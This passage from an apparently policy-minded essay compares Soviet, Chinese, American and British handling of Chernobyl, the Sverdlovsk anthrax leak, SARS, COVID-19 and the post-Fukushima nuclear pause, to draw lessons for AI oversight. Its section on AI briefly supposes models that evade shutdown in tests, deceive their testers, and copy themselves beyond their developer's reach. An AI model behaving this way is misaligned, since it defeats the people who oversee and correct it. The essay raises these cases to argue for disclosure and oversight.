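Another cause was the belief that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety, a belief that may be especially attractive to a state used to giving orders. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later admitted that years of running military reactors without accidents had encouraged it. Because of this belief, the reactor's survival depended on the operators following certain instructions, but no one had told them which ones.

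### From operator error to faulty design

The leadership learned of the design problem quickly. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government inquiry, told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that the staff's mistakes were the main cause of the accident but that the reactor also had "serious flaws" (National Security Archive, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986*, 1986). He called for an end to building RBMK reactors (Savranskaya, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2020). When a deputy minister insisted that the reactors were reliable if staff followed the rules, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the reactors "should be banned", according to a transcript at the National Security Archive.

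In public, Soviet officials put more emphasis on broken rules. Later that month the Politburo announced that it had found "gross breaches" of the rules, according to *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. A Soviet expert had said the previous week that the country would keep building such reactors. In August, Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the accident resulted from an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators. They conceded that the void effect had made it worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they said nothing about the rods, and the IAEA's advisers accepted their explanation as plausible.

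Some Western analysts then found the omission by calculation. They could not reproduce the power surge from steam alone, so they looked for an additional cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Once they had the Shteynberg report, the IAEA's advisers re-examined the alleged violations.

| What the operators did | First account (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
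|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden by safety procedures | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disabled the emergency core cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor too |
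| Ran all eight main pumps | Unsatisfactory, with excessive flow | No document forbade using eight, but some flow rates were too high |
| Left too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than anyone had admitted |

The IAEA's advisers still condemned the operators' decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. But they moved much of the blame to the reactor's design, the weak regulator and a lack of "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. By then Dyatlov had received a ten-year sentence, of which he served three.

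The chairman of the later inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that, even in the last years of Soviet rule, the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over data recorded by the reactor's control devices. The inquiry, itself a Soviet body, still did the most to correct the Soviet account. But it worked under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, so its success is better evidence for openness than for the system that built the reactor.

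### A slow admission and a very large response

The first report to the Politburo said the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the city of Pripyat, where the plant's workers lived. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) summarises a later letter to the party leadership from the journalist Vladimir Gubarev, who wrote that the radiation levels in the city had been known within an hour and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Civil defence officials wanted to warn and evacuate people promptly, while the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, worried more about their own legitimacy.

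According to *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995), Moscow learned early on 27 April that the reactor itself was damaged. The evacuation began at 14:00 that day, more than 36 hours after the explosion. Of the city's 45,000 residents, about 40,000 had left by the next morning, and 5,000 stayed to run the plant and essential services. The authorities eventually moved 135,000 people from the wider area.

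Other countries learned of the accident before Moscow told them. Radioactive dust reached Sweden, some 900 miles away, in about a day, and Swedish experts worked out roughly what had happened. Sweden's diplomatic enquiries were unsuccessful until it threatened to go to the IAEA, according to *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened*. The Soviet news agency TASS published a brief notice on 28 April.

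That same day, the Politburo discussed what to disclose. According to the minutes (National Security Archive, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986*, 1986), the head of the KGB said that the population was calm but that "only a small circle of people" knew. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway, and Andrei Gromyko, the longtime foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. Nobody argued for silence, which was hardly possible by then.

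The concealment also took other forms. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the newspaper Izvestia found that the ministry did this to reduce the number of people who would need examination and treatment. Governments sometimes relax such limits in an emergency for a different reason, because moving people also does harm. Another secret instruction recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and selling it around the country as sausages and tinned food.

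Once the leaders grasped the scale of the accident, they could call on almost anyone. About 600,000 people worked on the clean-up between 1986 and 1990, and the air force flew 18,818 missions. Helicopters dropped sand, boron and lead onto the burning reactor. A democracy might have struggled to send so many people into such danger, and the work harmed many Soviet workers' health. The 240,000 who worked closest to the plant in 1986 and 1987 received the highest doses, averaging an estimated 170 millisieverts in 1986, more than three times the annual American limit for radiation workers. Some of them complained in a letter that autumn that they lacked warm clothing and proper medical care, and Gorbachev signed a resolution calling their treatment "unacceptably heartless", Savranskaya writes.

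Estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl differ enormously. The Soviet government reported 31 deaths in 1986. A 2005 UN study attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation up to that time and projected about 4,000 among clean-up workers and evacuees, whereas Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004.

The repairs to the other RBMKs also came fast after the accident, though the Soviet state could have ordered them at any time before it. Officials announced the main measures in less than a month and a half. Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and used more enriched fuel, which together reduced the void effect. They redesigned the rods to remove the column of water, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and installed a separate system that acts in under 2.5 seconds. New rules banned steady operation below 700 megawatts and doubled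 the minimum number of rods. The IAEA's advisers noted that this list came from Soviet officials, and in 1991 Shteynberg's commission described the work as incomplete. The commission also thought the speed of the announcement showed that the designers had already known what to fix.

### The American comparison

The closest American case is the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted. The operators there had also not received a warning about an earlier incident. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the staff had misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to alert its customers, but even in a country with elections and a free press, the company sent no warning before the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

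The United States did better after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months, and the industry set up an organisation to share operating experience between plants. In his foreword to INSAG-7, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons, including the need to review operating experience systematically and train operators better. American designers did not try to blame the staff, and an operator who had made two wrong decisions that night avoided prosecution and later wrote openly about them. This gave other operators less reason to hide their mistakes.

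The comparison with Three Mile Island favors the United States in one respect, because a strong containment building there kept most of the radioactivity inside and left less harm to conceal. The US government was much more secretive about its military nuclear facilities. In December 1949 it deliberately released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state to test monitoring equipment, and the people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Military secrecy can therefore block warnings in a democracy too, although journalists and residents eventually forced the government to release the Hanford records.

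### A weapons programme after the ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile germs for use as weapons. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet government secretly maintained and expanded its existing programme for decades (Medical Xpress, 2016). Part of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and the army's own laboratories worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

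In 1969 President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme on his own authority, without waiting for a treaty or for Moscow to act. An elected president had made the kind of swift, unilateral decision that defenders of authoritarian rule usually present as its advantage. Nixon gave up little, because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for biological ones. The American programme had also endangered the public in secret. In 1950 the navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco, and the residents found out only in the 1970s.

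The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in giving up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Without inspections, neither side could prove otherwise. Because the Soviet programme violated a treaty the government had signed, anyone who reported an accident would also have been exposing a crime by the state.

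### The anthrax cloud over Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 Soviet physicians went to the United States to defend the official explanation, describing 96 cases, 79 of them in the gut and 17 on the skin. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found this plausible but wanted more evidence, and were able to visit the city in 1992 and 1993.

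The KGB had taken the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the epidemic from other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They checked a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, against gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends about where the victims had lived and worked. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contaminated meat would not explain.

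The team then mapped where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south-southeast from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five of the patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip. They were army reservists who had attended classes at a base there, and the first class was on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the airport showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, but fewer than 2% of the readings from the rest of April showed wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day, and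 estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. Most victims took at least that long to fall ill, and one person who died did not fall ill for about six weeks. If the compound's staff knew what had happened, a prompt warning from them would have given doctors time to offer antibiotics to everyone in the strip. Medical teams later gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible. Checkpoints also confiscated meat, police shot stray dogs, and posters warned residents about the wrong danger, none of which helped.

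The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. A Russian disarmament official soon cast doubt on his statement. Meselson and colleagues could not establish what work the compound was doing that day or how the spores got out, so nobody outside it could learn how to prevent a similar accident. According to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*, Russia again treats the cause as an open question.

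### Lessons for AI and their limits

A hospital or power company that uses an AI model is somewhat like the Chernobyl shift. It did not build the system, it follows the developer's instructions, and it trusts that the off switch will work. If the developer's tests show that the model sometimes evades shutdown, the people running it need to know. A report to a ministry would not be enough, because the Leningrad accident showed that it is dangerous when only the designers understand a near miss.

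The Soviet state built, ran and inspected its own dangerous systems. The closest matches today are Saudi Arabia's Humain and any military AI programme. Most leading Chinese developers are private, so Beijing can more easily punish a careless company without admitting a fault of its own, and rival companies may be glad to point out the problem. But a private company can also hide a finding from the state to protect a product. A Chinese ministry might then have no record of the danger, whereas the Soviet ministries at least had the Leningrad findings in their files.

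Foreigners could detect or reconstruct both Soviet accidents because radioactive dust from Chernobyl crossed borders and the people killed by the anthrax leak had been downwind of it. An AI system that deceives its testers inside a closed laboratory leaves no comparable trace. Outsiders can examine a model once its developer has published the weights, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. A secret military model would be even harder to find. A treaty against building one would, like the Biological Weapons Convention, lack a way to verify compliance unless inspectors could check computers and data centres.

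The largest difference between a reactor and an AI model is that people can copy a model. Soviet engineers knew where every RBMK was and could modify each one, and soldiers could bury the wreckage of the one that exploded. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix it even faster, perhaps within hours. But once the weights are public, or an AI system has copied itself onto machines its developer can't find, there is no single site to seal off. The Soviet Union was at its most impressive in the Chernobyl cleanup, to which it sent 600,000 people, but mobilizing people on that scale would be of little use against a dangerous model already in circulation.

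## China's epidemics: SARS and COVID-19

Comparing China's responses to two similar epidemics can help show whether an authoritarian state learns from failure. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002, and officials hid its spread until the following April. The government then built a system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. When COVID-19, caused by a related coronavirus, appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the state acted about three months faster than against SARS. But local officials bypassed the new system, and police punished a doctor for warning his colleagues.

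### The SARS cover-up

The political scientist Yanzhong Huang traced the cover-up in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The response went fairly well at first. Health workers in Guangdong noticed a strange pneumonia by mid-December, and experts from the health ministry arrived on 20 January 2003. A week later, investigators finished a report and marked it "top secret", so only top provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. By the time the province sent a bulletin to hospitals, most of the staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday.

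By law, an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked prosecution. Local officials also had no legal duty to report the new pneumonia, because it was not on the list of diseases they had to track.

On 8 February text messages about a "deadly flu" began to spread in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, and three days later officials admitted to 305 cases. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped further reporting on 23 February, shortly before the annual session of the National People's Congress. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the secret report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. When the first patient reached a Beijing hospital on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the disease.

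Beijing's city government also hid the scale of its outbreak from the party leadership. The army, which ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals, withheld its figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the State Council declared SARS under effective control, relying on a briefing from the ministry. The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had 12 cases, according to the Hoover Institution.

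Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at an army hospital, knew that the official account was false. He e-mailed two television stations, which did not follow up, and on 9 April Time magazine published his accusation on its website. Jiang knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, but a deputy health minister said the same day that the whole city had 22. According to a second Hoover Institution analysis, even after that, doctors at another military hospital reportedly moved 40 patients to a hotel to hide them from World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors.

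On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee warned officials against hiding cases, and three days later the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Inspectors searched for unreported cases in 26 provinces. By the end of May the state had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Beijing had 18,000 people in quarantine by early May, and the last two SARS patients left hospital on 16 August. The disease had infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349.

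The State Council's meeting of 2 April changed little, but the Politburo's warning two weeks later mobilised the whole country. This fits the view that bargaining among Chinese agencies ends once the top leaders care enough. However, much of the pressure on the leaders had come from abroad. The WHO had advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, its first such advice in 55 years, and a retired doctor had had to turn to an American magazine to publish what he knew.

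Punishing officials also gave local leaders another reason to lie, because they were now personally answerable for cases in their areas. Huang found that when superiors demanded fewer cases, the reported number soon fell. He also points out that Canada struggled to control SARS, and that the secret January report had not described the disease as highly contagious. Some of the delay therefore came from ordinary scientific ignorance.

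### The virus escapes from a laboratory

SARS returned in the spring of 2004, this time through laboratory research. A 26-year-old woman fell ill in late March after two weeks in a laboratory at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, and a 31-year-old man who worked there fell ill in mid-April, according to CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004). The woman's mother also caught the disease and died on 19 April. China reported the outbreak on 22 April, closed the institute the next day and quarantined hundreds of people. Nine people caught SARS and one died, Fleck reported in the WHO's journal (*SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*). A later check of the laboratory's staff found two more people who had apparently had undetected SARS in February.

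Neither of the two researchers was known to have handled live virus, although the institute had experimented with it in February and March, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). Most likely, somebody took virus into an ordinary laboratory believing that a chemical treatment had killed it. The health ministry released its findings on 1 July, and the head of the national disease control centre, which ran the institute, resigned.

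This accident is probably the closest of the older ones to what could go wrong in an AI laboratory. The researchers were studying the danger to protect people from it, and they seem to have relied on a safety step that nobody had checked well enough. China handled the accident much better than the previous year's epidemic. It told the world within weeks of the first illness and let WHO investigators into the institute twice.

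Laboratory accidents happen in democracies as well as authoritarian states. Singapore and Taiwan each had one laboratory infection in 2003, and neither spread. Taiwan is a democracy, while V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy. Yet Singapore investigated its case openly and reviewed the safety of its other high-containment laboratories, so a government without competitive elections can still examine its own mistakes.

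### The reporting system built after SARS

Until the mid-1980s, counties sent their disease figures up the hierarchy by post, and they took 30 to 40 days to reach the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers helped later, but the figures still passed through every level. In early 2004 China replaced this chain with an online system, which cost 730 million yuan. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that by April 2014 the system covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above.

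A doctor who diagnoses a listed disease such as tuberculosis enters the patient's details, the date of onset and the likely route of infection. Disease control officials in Beijing can see the case at once. Hospitals without a connection to the reporting system must complete a report card within two hours and send the case to the district disease control centre, according to *Application of Big Data Technology for COVID-19 Prevention and Control in China*. In 2008 China added software that compares new reports with past figures and issues warnings automatically.

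New laws accompanied the system. Regulations issued in May 2003 required officials to report health emergencies promptly and truthfully, but did not give the public a right to be informed. China revised its infectious diseases law in 2004 and passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007. TC260 later adapted the four phases of the 2007 law to AI.

The online system worked well for known diseases. A new disease has no entry to select, so in 2004 China set up a separate channel for pneumonia of unknown cause. Doctors needed an expert committee's approval before reporting such a case. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the authorities temporarily dropped that requirement. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, according to *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*.

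Reports rose from about two a week to more than 200. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities restored the approval step, and reporting fell again. The decision was understandable, because most of the extra reports were presumably false alarms, but it meant that a committee again had to approve doctors' reports before they reached Beijing. A government that wants AI developers to report near misses would face the same choice between investigating many false alarms and letting someone near the source decide which incidents to report.

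### Wuhan in December and January

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 December 2019 | The earliest known patients fall ill |
| 27 December | Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, reports a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases |
| 30 December | The city health commission alerts hospitals internally; Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases on its website |
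| 1 January 2020 | The city closes the Huanan seafood market; police say they have dealt with eight people for spreading rumours |
| 3 January | Police make Li sign a reprimand |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| 20 January | The government confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown |

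Zhang's warning reached local disease control officials on the day she gave it, and a national team arrived in Wuhan on 31 December. But hospitals deferred to the city's health officials and did not enter the first cases in the national system. The director of the national disease control centre reportedly learned of the outbreak from internal notices leaked online. The system technically allowed hospitals to report cases without going through local government, but they still answered to local officials and waited for their permission.

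The WHO learned about the outbreak in a similar way. Its China office found the Wuhan commission's notice online, and its headquarters saw a media report on ProMED, an international alert service, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).

Li Wenliang had told his classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to the market had SARS. He was nearly right, since the new virus was a close relative. The police letter accused him of making false statements that had "severely disturbed the social order". He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. The public anger that followed was among the strongest Chinese censors had ever faced. In March a national inquiry found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* treats such attempts to discipline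 people who shared information as one of the main issues of those weeks.

China revised its infectious diseases law in response. The new version, in force since September 2025, protects people from liability if they report a suspected outbreak that turns out to be a false alarm. It might not have protected Li, however, because he warned other doctors and did not file a report with the authorities.

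The first case definition also hid the spread of the virus. To count as a suspected case, a patient needed pneumonia with fever, abnormal lung scans and an abnormal white cell count. The patient also needed either to have shown no improvement after three days of antibiotics or to have a link to the market or to a similar patient. This excluded mild cases. The virus was already passing between people elsewhere in the city. A later search found 174 people who had fallen ill in December, and about 45% of them had no history of visiting any market, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

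Chinese scientists identified the cause of the outbreak much faster in 2020 than in 2003. In 2003 the national disease control centre's chief virologist wrongly blamed the bacterium chlamydia after examining two samples, and scientists did not identify the SARS virus until April. In 2020 a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen had sequenced the new virus's genome by 5 January. The health authorities had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission, but Zhang let an Australian colleague post the sequence online on 11 January. The next day officials closed his laboratory for "rectification". Scientists around the world used the genome to design tests within days.

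Politics slowed the response, as it had in 2003. Wuhan and then Hubei province held their annual legislative sessions between 6 and 17 January, and for most of that time the Wuhan health commission announced no new cases. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. Officials gave the public no such warning for six more days, and on 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for some 40,000 households.

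The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* reported that an independent panel set up by the WHO judged that local and national authorities in China could have acted "more forcefully" in January. Still, national action came about seven weeks after the first known illness, compared with about five months for SARS. Better laboratories and officials who remembered 2003 probably account for much of that improvement. But seven weeks was too long because COVID-19 spread more easily than SARS, often through people with mild symptoms or none.

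### What earlier action would have prevented

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated the harm caused by the delay. Its model divides the people of 340 Chinese cities into those who can still catch the virus, those incubating it, those who can pass it on, and those who have recovered or whom officials have isolated. It calculates how many people move from one group to the next each day from 1 December 2019. The researchers used phone location data from the internet company Baidu to estimate travel between cities and contact within them. They first reproduced the actual outbreak, then reran the model with different starting dates for the containment measures.

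| Start of measures | Cases in mainland China by 29 February | Middle half of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer | 93% to 97% |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer | 81% to 90% |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer | 50% to 82% |
| Actual dates | About 114,000 | 77,000 to 165,000 |
| One week later | 3 times as many | 2 to 4 times |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many | 5 to 10 times |
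| Three weeks later | 18 times as many | 11 to 26 times |

The 95% figure, often quoted as a measure of the harm done by the cover-up, overstates what openness alone could have achieved. It applies to action three weeks before the lockdown, on 2 January, when Wuhan had announced 27 cases. Hardly any government would have closed a city of 11 million people on that evidence. Action one week before the lockdown is a fairer test, because the national health authorities had already issued their private warning by 16 January. Acting then would have left about 39,000 cases by the end of February.

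Lai and colleagues also estimated that there would have been about five times as many cases without early detection and isolation of patients, and 2.6 times as many without social distancing. Detection was also the measure that secrecy damaged most, because doctors and patients have to know what to look for.

The model used infection rates from the first patients in Wuhan, who had symptoms, so it may have missed many mild cases. Its results do not rule out that the season helped to slow the virus, and phone data include little information about children. The model also counts cases only in China, so it cannot show whether earlier action would have prevented the pandemic.

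### Two good years and a sudden exit

Once the leadership decided to act, China controlled the virus better than almost any other large country. It sealed off cities, tested whole populations repeatedly and tracked people through passes on their phones. By the end of 2020 it had reported 4,791 deaths, about three per million people, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The real number was probably higher, and Wuhan raised its own count by half in April 2020. But even several times the official toll would have been very low. For most of 2020 and 2021, life in most of China was also more normal than in Europe or the United States.

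China's lockdowns and quarantines did more harm after the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown in the spring of 2022, and some had trouble getting food or medical care. In September a bus taking people to quarantine crashed and killed 27 of them. The economy grew by 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%.

China's leaders had tied their prestige to the zero-COVID policy, which made it harder for anyone to argue for changing it. In May 2022 the Politburo's Standing Committee promised to fight anyone who doubted or distorted the policy. When the head of the WHO said that month that it was not sustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Although the state could confine millions of people to their homes, it had given boosters to only about 40% of people over 80 by November 2022.

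That month a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that pandemic barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied, and protests broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of its controls, in winter and with little preparation. The virus was already spreading widely, so the protests may have hastened a change that was coming anyway. The government could have planned the exit for a warmer season, after a vaccination drive and with antiviral drugs in stock.

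The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths from COVID-19 between early December and early February. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), in JAMA Network Open, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January alone, with a very wide range of 0.7 million to 4.4 million. They used obituaries from three Chinese universities, whose staff are not typical of the population, and the frequency of internet searches about funerals. Several other teams' models gave totals between 1 million and 1.5 million. Even the lowest of these figures is more than eight times the official count. Relative to population, the estimate of 1.87 million is still well below the American toll.

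### Taiwan and Britain

Taiwan acted earlier than China. In the early hours of 31 December 2019, a senior official at its disease control agency saw Li Wenliang's warning, which somebody had copied onto a Taiwanese internet forum. The same day, Taiwan wrote to the WHO and began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the aircraft. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020 without a general lockdown. Taiwan had the advantages of being an island that could close its borders easily and of having been through SARS. But its officials also acted on an unconfirmed warning from a doctor, which the police in Wuhan had treated as an offence.

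Britain acted late, ordering a lockdown on 23 March 2020, two months after Wuhan's, although its scientists had followed events in China and Italy closely. Ministers had the information they needed but hesitated to act on it. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, criticised many governments for wasting February 2020 in the same way.

Britain did much more than China to examine its failure. A public inquiry with legal powers took evidence from ministers under oath, and the government went to court to withhold some of their private messages and lost. In November 2025 the inquiry reported that a lockdown one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Its findings give a future government a detailed account of what to change. China replaced the party leaders of Hubei province and Wuhan in February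 2020 and held a narrow inquiry into Li's case. It has not allowed any independent public inquiry into its response, and a court jailed Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist who had filmed in Wuhan, for four years.

### The missing evidence on the origin

Nobody has established where the COVID-19 virus came from. The latest WHO assessment, by a panel of independent experts, found that most of the available evidence supports natural spread from animals to people. But the virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. The panel found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out an accident during research, because it had not received the information it needed.

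When it published the assessment, WHO (2025) stated that China had not given it hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The panel had also asked for laboratory workers' health records. The WHO still lacked crucial details in March 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

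China has partly cooperated. Its scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan, as an earlier mission had recommended, and reported no sign of infection before December 2019. But genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market in early 2020 became available to foreign scientists only in 2023. Some of the data showed traces of wild animals that can catch the virus. The United States has also withheld information. Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* reports that the WHO asked for the intelligence behind US claims of a laboratory leak and received nothing.

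The secrecy does not show that a laboratory was at fault. Officials might instead want to hide a poorly regulated trade in wild animals, or refuse on principle to let foreigners inspect Chinese institutions. If the laboratories were not involved, their records could help clear them. Without this evidence, other countries cannot tell whether to worry more about markets or research, either of which could start the next pandemic.

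In 2004, after a laboratory accident made nine people ill, China quickly admitted it, let in investigators and published its findings. China has disclosed much less about COVID-19, which has killed an estimated 20 million people. The comparison is only suggestive, because China's leadership and its relations with the West, among other things, also changed between the two episodes. But a government may find it easier to admit a small accident than an enormous one. If so, its openness about minor AI incidents would be a poor guide to how it would behave after a catastrophe.

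## China after Fukushima and after the first gene-edited babies

Twice since 2011, China has held back a technology it wanted to lead the world in. It stopped approving nuclear power stations five days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan in March 2011. In November 2018, it halted the work of the scientist He Jiankui four days after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Binding laws took years longer. In both cases, experts had described the danger beforehand, but the government did little until there was an incident everyone could see.

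### The nuclear pause

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. China had 14 reactors in operation and was building more than any other country. *China responds to Fukushima* (Zhou, 2012) reports that the government at first said its plans would not change. But on 16 March the State Council, under Premier Wen Jiabao, changed them. The People's Republic of China's *National Report* (2012), written for an international meeting on the accident, lists four orders: inspect every nuclear facility, tighten the management of operating plants, stop construction of any plant that fell short of the most advanced standards, and approve no new projects until the country had a nuclear safety plan.

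The pause held up few of the reactors that already had approval. There were about 34 of these, 26 of them under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, and building continued during the inspections. The State Council suspended four approved reactors that were due to start that year, and an experimental one at Shidaowan was also delayed. The pause also held up all the projects still awaiting approval, which were numerous. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan 2012) reported that some officials had expected as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015. *Time for a Safety Check* (Busby 2011), published during the suspension, was largely right to call it merely a "strategic pause".

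Two months earlier, in January 2011, the State Council's own research office had warned the leadership that provinces and companies were too eager to build new plants. It wanted fewer CPR-1000 reactors, an improved version of an older French design, because it estimated that third-generation reactors were a hundred times safer. It also said that most countries employed 30 to 40 regulatory staff per reactor, while China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) had only 1,000 people and would need more than four times as many by 2020.

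This is good evidence that an unwelcome technical warning from inside the Chinese state can reach its leaders. It is impossible to know whether they would have acted on it without Fukushima, since they had only two months before the accident. But at the end of 2010 China was still expected to build 57 reactors of the criticised type, and after the accident it approved no more of them.

### What the inspectors found

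The inspections lasted nine months. Each operator first examined its own plant. Officials from the nuclear, energy and earthquake authorities then questioned the results and visited the site, and outside experts reviewed the findings. The National Report concluded that the plants "basically" met the latest international standards and that a natural disaster like Japan's was extremely unlikely at Chinese sites.

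The inspectors still found 16 areas that needed work within three years, by Zhou's count, and some plants had no guidelines for managing a severe accident. Most of the repairs dealt with what went wrong in Japan. Higher sea walls at some plants would keep out floods, and sealed doors and cable openings would protect the equipment if water came over the wall. If a plant lost all power, mobile generators and pumps would keep the core cool. Devices that remove hydrogen would prevent explosions like those that wrecked the Fukushima buildings. The environment ministry estimated that improving safety at 41 reactors would cost 80 billion yuan, about $13 billion.

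In February 2012 the State Council sent both the inspection report and the draft safety plan back for more work, which Zhou says rarely happens at that level. It approved them on 31 May, and the government published them in June and asked for comments. The scrutiny inside the government seems to have been real, but outsiders had been unable to follow it for over a year. In March 2012 the Christian Science Monitor's *China's nuclear power plant review* complained that an official had mentioned "problems in 14 areas" only in passing.

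### The restart and what has lasted

Approvals resumed on 24 October 2012, nineteen months after the suspension. Wen promised a "small number" of projects a year, whereas builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* adds that only coastal sites would be approved until 2015, and only third-generation designs. Many of these designs have passive cooling, which works for a time without pumps or outside power. The new safety plan required the chance of core damage in a new reactor to be below one in 100,000 per year. If the calculations are right, a fleet of 100 such reactors would have at most one damaged core per thousand years on average.

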